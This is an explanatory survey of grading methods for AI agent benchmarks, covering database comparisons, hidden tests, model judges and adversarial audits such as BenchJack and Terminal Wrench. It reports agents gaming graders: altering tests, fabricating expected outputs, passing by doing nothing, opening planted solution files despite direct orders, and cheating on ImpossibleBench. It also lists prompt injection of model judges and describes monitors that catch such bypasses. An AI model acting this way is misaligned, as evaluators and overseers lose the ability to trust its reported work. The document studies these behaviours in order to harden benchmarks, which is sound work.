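Anthropic advises against grading fixed sequences of calls. In a τ²-bench flight-booking task it describes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but failed the evaluation as written. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, where a model may find an unexpected but correct route. It recommends outcome-based checks, such as a language model that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem successfully and safely, although judging the safety of the steps still grades part of the process.

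Process grading is useful because correct outcomes can hide serious faults. Cao and colleagues found breaches of procedure in many successful τ-bench runs. They also calculated a stricter success rate, which counts a run only if it reaches the right outcome and passes six further checks. These cover the company's rules, the accuracy of what the agent tells the customer, and whether the agent respects the customer's wishes. On retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 reached the right outcome more often than Kimi K2 Thinking (68% to 61%) but scored lower on the stricter measure (16% to 27%).

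The researchers read all 131 airline runs in which the judge had found a fault behind a successful outcome, and confirmed its finding in 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. They did not measure how many faults it missed. Under the stricter rate, any fault disqualifies a run, so a small misstatement of policy counts as much as an unauthorised refund.

Some runs succeeded by accident because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out. A grader that checks only the outcome can't distinguish these runs from deliberate successes.

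Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argue that benchmarks should add a checklist of required steps to the usual answer key. They wrote checklists for 20 research questions and had a language model mark each item. One question asks for the total points that Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in a particular race. GPT-4.1-mini received a weighted compliance score of 97 out of 100 for following the required steps, but it misidentified the drivers and got the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 answered correctly but scored 84, losing marks because it added up the points itself instead of using the required code tool.

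Critics of process grading could use the same example, since GPT-4.1 only had to add five small numbers and got the sum right. Gritta and colleagues respond that the skipped step was mandatory, whether or not it should have been. That is a good reason to penalise the agent in a bank or hospital where the procedure has legal force, but a poor one for testing whether GPT-4.1 can answer research questions.

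Outcome grading is better for comparing what agents can accomplish, especially when they use different tools or interfaces and mistakes are easy to undo. Process grading is more useful for finding out why an agent fails, for choosing between attempts when the right answer is unknown, and for deciding whether an agent is safe to deploy where a wrong action costs money or breaks a rule. Benchmark designers can also use it to check whether successful agents did the work the task was meant to require.

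Some evaluations combine the two approaches. IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* describes a benchmark in which software replays each trajectory against live tools and checks every intermediate step while allowing several valid routes. Even Anthropic's example of a refund evaluation requires calls that verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation, but it doesn't specify their order.

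For the refund task, a designer could require the agent to log in, view the correct bill and make the right ledger entry, and forbid refunds on any other order. The rejected call in the five-call run breaks none of these rules, so it should be counted in a separate measure of reliability. Refunding order 4471 at call 3 and then reversing the refund would be a more serious mistake. A minefield would detect it, but the TER and a check of the final balances would not, because every call would be valid and the balances would be correct.

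## Checking the final result and auditing the checks

Refunding order 4471 and then reversing the refund leaves every balance correct, so whether a final check detects it depends on exactly what the check compares. Final checks make two kinds of error. A false accept passes wrong work, and a false reject fails correct work. If an agent really completes a share $p$ of the tasks, the benchmark reports

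$$\text{score} = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)a$$

where $a$ is the share of wrong results that the grader accepts and $r$ is the share of correct results that it rejects. If both are 10%, an agent that completes half the tasks scores exactly 50%, because the errors cancel out. But an agent that completes 90% scores 82%, and one that completes 10% scores 18%, so the benchmark makes the two look more alike than they are.

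### Comparing the database before and after

When a task changes records, the usual check compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave. E-Bench and τ-bench both do this. For the refund, the designer runs the reference solution on a fresh copy of the ledger and saves the change, which is one new entry of 36.20 for order 4417. After the agent's run, the grader works out what the agent added and removed:

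$$\text{added} = L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{removed} = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

$L$ is the list of ledger entries. The run passes if the added entries match the saved change and the agent removed nothing. A weaker grader would check only whether the expected entry is in the ledger.

| Agent's changes to the ledger | Grader looks for the expected entry | Grader compares all changes |
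|---|---|---|
| One refund of 36.20 for order 4417 | Pass | Pass |
| None | Fail | Fail |
| One refund of 63.20 for order 4417 | Fail | Fail |
| Two refunds of 36.20 for order 4417 | Pass | Fail |
| The correct refund, plus one for order 4418 | Pass | Fail |
| The correct refund, plus one for order 4471 and its reversal | Pass | Fail |

Even a grader that compares all changes can miss the duplicate refund. The ledger gives each entry its own number and time, which differ from run to run, so the grader has to ignore them. Without them, the two refunds look identical. If the grader stores the added entries as a set, which keeps only one copy of each item, it finds a single refund of 36.20 and passes the run, although the customer received 72.40. The grader therefore has to count identical entries.

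The grader also has to check more than the ledger. Zhu and colleagues found that OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computing tasks, checks only the parts of the system that the task concerns, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass. But a grader that compares everything can reject correct work. For example, if the billing tool stores the time of the last login, two correct runs will leave different databases. The designer has to list the fields that may vary, and the grader will miss any mistakes in those fields.

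### Tasks that a do-nothing agent passes

Sometimes the correct result is an unchanged database. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. The task doesn't require specific text in the reply, so an agent that stops immediately also leaves the database unchanged and passes.

Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent that replies with the entire database passes slightly more of both, 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, because a few tasks check only whether the reply contains a certain piece of text.

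A designer can close this gap by requiring the agent to give a reason found only in the records, or by grading the lookup itself. Paired tasks like those in AGENTABSTAIN would also work, because an agent that does nothing would fail the possible task in every pair. The checklist also recommends publishing a trivial agent's score, so readers can see how much of a result requires no work.

### Errors in hidden tests

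In programming tasks, hidden tests usually replace the database comparison. They produce false accepts when they don't cover the case a patch gets wrong. One SWE-bench task was to fix how seaborn, a Python charting library, handles missing values when fitting a curve. The hidden test deletes the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. It passed the test, but it fails on ordinary data where a row is missing only one of the two values.

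False rejects are common too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a screening of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in which 93 developers flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. That screening produced SWE-bench Verified, but a later study found tests that accepted wrong patches in 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

Many false rejects occur because the original developers wrote the tests for their own solution. In WideSWE, Wang and colleagues revised such tests under two rules.

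Their first rule is to relax constraints that concern only the implementation, such as the name of a private function or the exact wording of an error message. In one task, the agent must add an optional random number generator to TensorDict, a library for organising numerical data. The task description requires a TypeError, Python's error for a value of the wrong type, when the generator is unsupported. The developers' test passed in 1.5 as the generator and required a TypeError with a message containing "generator must be", so an agent that worded the message differently would have failed. The revised test still requires the TypeError but accepts any message.

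Loosening a test like this can let wrong code through. Python normally also raises a TypeError when a function receives an argument it doesn't recognise, so code without the new option could pass by accident. The revised test therefore first makes the same call with a valid generator, which has to succeed.

The second rule is to remove checks for functionality that nobody requested. In a task for the Nextcloud calendar, users wanted separate default reminders for timed and all-day events. The developers also added new reminder choices, such as 45 minutes and three hours, and their tests required them. The researchers removed the checks for the new choices and kept the ones for the separate defaults.

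The team revised tests in 88 of the 120 tasks. The first rule applied to 87 tasks and the second to 16, with 15 tasks in both groups. One researcher proposed each revision, and two others had to agree that it did not weaken the required behaviour. The team then confirmed that the revised tests still reject the original code and accept the reference solution. This check is minimal because it doesn't show whether the tests still reject a patch that is almost right. The figure of 88 counts tasks with at least one overly strict test, so it doesn't measure how many correct patches would have failed.

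### A model as judge

Some results, such as written answers, can take too many forms for a simple program to compare. A language model can judge them, but its mistakes are harder to predict. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the language model judge accepted this. It also accepted empty replies to tasks marked as having no answer.

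According to Zhu and colleagues, judge errors and weak text matching inflated WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. If the travel question asked for a single number, a program could grade the answer. When a benchmark has to use a judge, the checklist recommends measuring the judge's accuracy and consistency in a pilot.

A judge that reads the conversation may also accept the agent's claims as true. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar fault in a model-written grader for a customer-service task. It accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database had no record of an identity check. Their own system relies on the database rather than the conversation when both bear on a requirement.

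Models can also help find false rejects. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed failed runs on τ-bench's airline tasks. Each model received the transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key. It attributed the failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy, had reasonably met the customer's request, and had most likely failed because of a fault in the task. Because this method examines only failed runs, it can't detect runs that pass when they shouldn't, such as those of an agent that does nothing.

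### The checklist's audit of ten benchmarks

The do-nothing result came from Zhu and colleagues' audit of ten benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. All ten had gaps in how they reported results, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

These counts treat a small fault and a fatal one alike. The researchers therefore ran experiments to measure how much some of the faults mattered:

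| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can alter the tests | 100% possible without solving any task |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing is often correct | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (web tasks) | Weak text matching and an unvalidated judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
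| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

OSWorld is the only one of these in which the fault lowered scores. Its graders check for particular elements on live web pages, and changes to the pages had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks.

The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications that some of them had developed. In one case, its grader searched a log for a certain command without confirming that the command ran. The repairs removed an overestimate of agents' performance of 33 percentage points.

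### Whether later versions fixed the faults

Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, has since revised it. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes corrections to wrong answer keys, ambiguous tasks and loose grading, many based on outside audits by Amazon and others. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found substantive changes in 29 of the 50 airline tasks between the June 2025 and March 2026 versions, although the text of the airline's policy was the same in both.

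An agent that does nothing still seems to get full marks on many of the revised airline tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested 146 airline and banking tasks and found that such an agent passes 23 of the airline tasks. That is nearly half, compared with 19 of 50 in the version that Zhu and colleagues audited. Zhang and colleagues call the benchmark τ²-bench, but Sierra introduced the banking tasks with τ³-bench, so the test probably covered the revised airline tasks.

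Others have dropped faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench presents a cleaned set with 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The excluded tasks had problems such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, required actions that the airline's policy forbids, and flight dates that had already passed. Those faults mostly make correct agents fail. The page doesn't mention excluding tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, so the cleaned set may still contain some.

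Repairing a benchmark task can change its pass rate substantially. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares pass rates, averaged over many agents, in versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The rate rose from 5% to 80% on a task that requires a single file to work in two programming languages, which suggests that version 2.0 had been failing capable agents. The rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% on a task that involves fixing the layout of a document. A faulty build had left that task's grader without the correct answer, so it had been accepting wrong outputs. The rates for many other revised tasks changed by only a few points, which could be chance.

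### Testing a grader with known answers

Designers can find many of these faults before release by giving the grader results that they already know to be right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues did this systematically for τ²-bench. They derived four kinds of candidate from each task's reference solution:

| Candidate | Refund example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The agent refunds 36.20 on order 4417 | Pass |
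| No action | The agent stops immediately | Fail |
| Near-miss | The agent refunds 36.21, or skips one required step | Fail |
| Equivalent | The agent makes the correct refund after an extra lookup | Pass |

The grader gave the correct verdict on every candidate in 89 of the 146 tasks. In another 33, it rejected the run that took no action but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it rejected only 53% of the near-misses in these tasks, so an agent that skipped a step or got a value slightly wrong would often have passed. The remaining 24 were airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, including the 23 that reward taking no action.

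The graders never rejected an equivalent run. But these runs differed from the reference only in harmless additions, so they are a weak test for false rejects. A better test would include a solution that completes the task in a substantially different way, ideally written by someone who hasn't seen the reference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the candidates by deleting one check at a time from the grader and looking for a candidate whose verdict changed. If none did, the candidates were too weak to show whether that check worked. For the refund, deleting the check for unwanted entries would change no verdict in the table above, so the designer should add a duplicate refund as a candidate.

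Their project mainly aimed to have language models write graders. These graders mostly erred by rejecting correct work, whereas the official ones erred by accepting incorrect work. On Terminal-Bench, the graders from their system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 results that the researchers had produced by shortening the reference solution or corrupting its output. Some of the 44 may still have been correct, because a small corruption doesn't always break the task.

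The researchers describe passing their checks as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a grader. A grader that handles all of their candidates correctly may still fail on a result nobody thought to construct.

### Audits by an adversarial agent

In an adversarial audit, an agent tries to pass without doing the task, so it may find faults that the designer did not anticipate. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system for such audits. A coding agent first maps how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks. It then scans the code for known types of flaw and writes an exploit, a program meant to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent, so a high score shows that the flaw is real.

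The researchers sorted past incidents into eight classes of flaw. Each class has a fairly direct remedy:

| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | Grade in a separate, clean environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Keep answers out of reach until the run ends |
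| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text or files from the agent as code | Treat everything from the agent as data in a fixed format |
| Prompt injection | The agent's text can influence a model judge | Separate that text from the judge's instructions, and test the judge with hostile inputs |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough to pass | Extract the answer and compare its value |
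| Gaps in the grading logic | An easier property earns full marks | Test the grader with empty and nearly correct results |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on reports that the agent can alter | Produce the evidence where the agent cannot change it |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require | Grant only the access the task needs |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one exploit to cover them all.

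Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than some other types, but they and trust in untrusted output did the most damage, because one flaw of either type could expose the whole benchmark. The exploits show what an agent could do, but most agents may never try them, so these findings don't mean that published scores on these benchmarks are false.

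The researchers then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark before BenchJack attacked it again. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working after one round. But when BenchJack looked for new exploits, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. A designer who only reran the old exploits would have wrongly concluded that all ten were safe.

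Three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks on those four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) from nearly all to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design decisions that small repairs cannot undo, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. In Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, too, protecting the grading files prevented more exploits than any other single defence.

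The zeros also depend on the attacker. BenchJack and the repairing agent both ran on Claude Code, so they may have overlooked the same flaws. Repairs can make a grader too strict, so designers should rerun the reference solution and a few equivalent ones after each round.

### Flaws in individual tasks

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for flaws specific to individual tasks. They took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass without solving them as intended. From more than 40,000 trials, a language model picked out the runs that appeared to succeed, which left 395 candidate tasks. Further attacks and some manual checking confirmed that agents could bypass the grader in 331 of the 1,860 tasks (17.8%).

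Bercovich and colleagues found that 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (15.7%) had weaknesses in their own tests. This is compatible with BenchJack's near-perfect score on Terminal-Bench, because BenchJack exploited the set-up that all the tasks share. Moving the grader to a separate environment would fix the shared flaw but leave many of those 14 tasks exploitable.

In 2,243 of the 3,632 successful bypasses recorded, the agent's code passed the tests but did none of the real work. In 1,071, the agent fabricated the expected output, and some runs did both. Testing the code on hidden inputs, or recomputing the output from data the agent hasn't seen, would make both kinds of bypass harder.

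An audit's results also depend on which model plays the attacker. Even when told to look for a bypass, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts in the final stage, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An honest solution doesn't show whether the grader is secure, so an audit that relies on a single well-behaved model could miss many bypasses.

Failed attacks are only limited evidence of security. The trials averaged about 22 per task. If 22 independent attempts on a task all fail, the 95% upper limit on the attacker's chance of success per attempt is

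$$1 - 0.05^{1/22} \approx 13\%$$

The task could therefore still have a flaw that the same attacker would find about once in eight attempts. The calculation also doesn't cover a stronger attacker, or one with a different prompt. Auditors can prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it, but they can't rule out others.

Designers could instead look for bypasses in the runs that agents produce. Bercovich and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a monitor, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate runs. It caught 82% of the bypasses when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it had only the actions and their results. The true detection rates could be lower because a language model also helped label the runs.

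### Planted shortcuts

Roth and colleagues plant the shortcut themselves, so they don't need a judge to interpret the agent's intentions. In Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, the shortcut is a folder containing solutions and tests, and monitoring software records every time an agent reads or changes one of them. A script creates the folder, so the method works for any task in the same format.

The experiment tested five models with five prompts, ranging from no warning to a direct order not to read the folder of planted files. Under the direct order, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never opened the files, while GLM-5.2 opened them in 4.5% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.3%. With only the general warning against unintended solutions, agents tended to open the files more often on harder tasks. Half of the first accesses under that warning came in the first quarter of the run, so many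 agents took the shortcut before spending long on an honest attempt.

Roth and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds because the software detects only the planted shortcuts:

$$P(\text{agent uses a planted shortcut}) \leq P(\text{agent uses any shortcut})$$

An agent that exploits a weakness in the original task without opening the folder counts as honest. Some such weaknesses probably remain, although the researchers used Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which reviewers had already revised 28 of the 89 tasks.

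The rates give a minimum only for the modified benchmark, not for ordinary Terminal-Bench runs, because some agents that opened the folder might have solved the task honestly if it had not been there. Opening a file is also not always deceptive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

How often a model takes a shortcut can also vary widely with the kind of shortcut. The researchers tested four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and an agent can pass only by cheating. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another test of cheating by agents. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but cheated the least on ImpossibleBench, so designers who want to compare models need to plant several kinds of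 shortcut.
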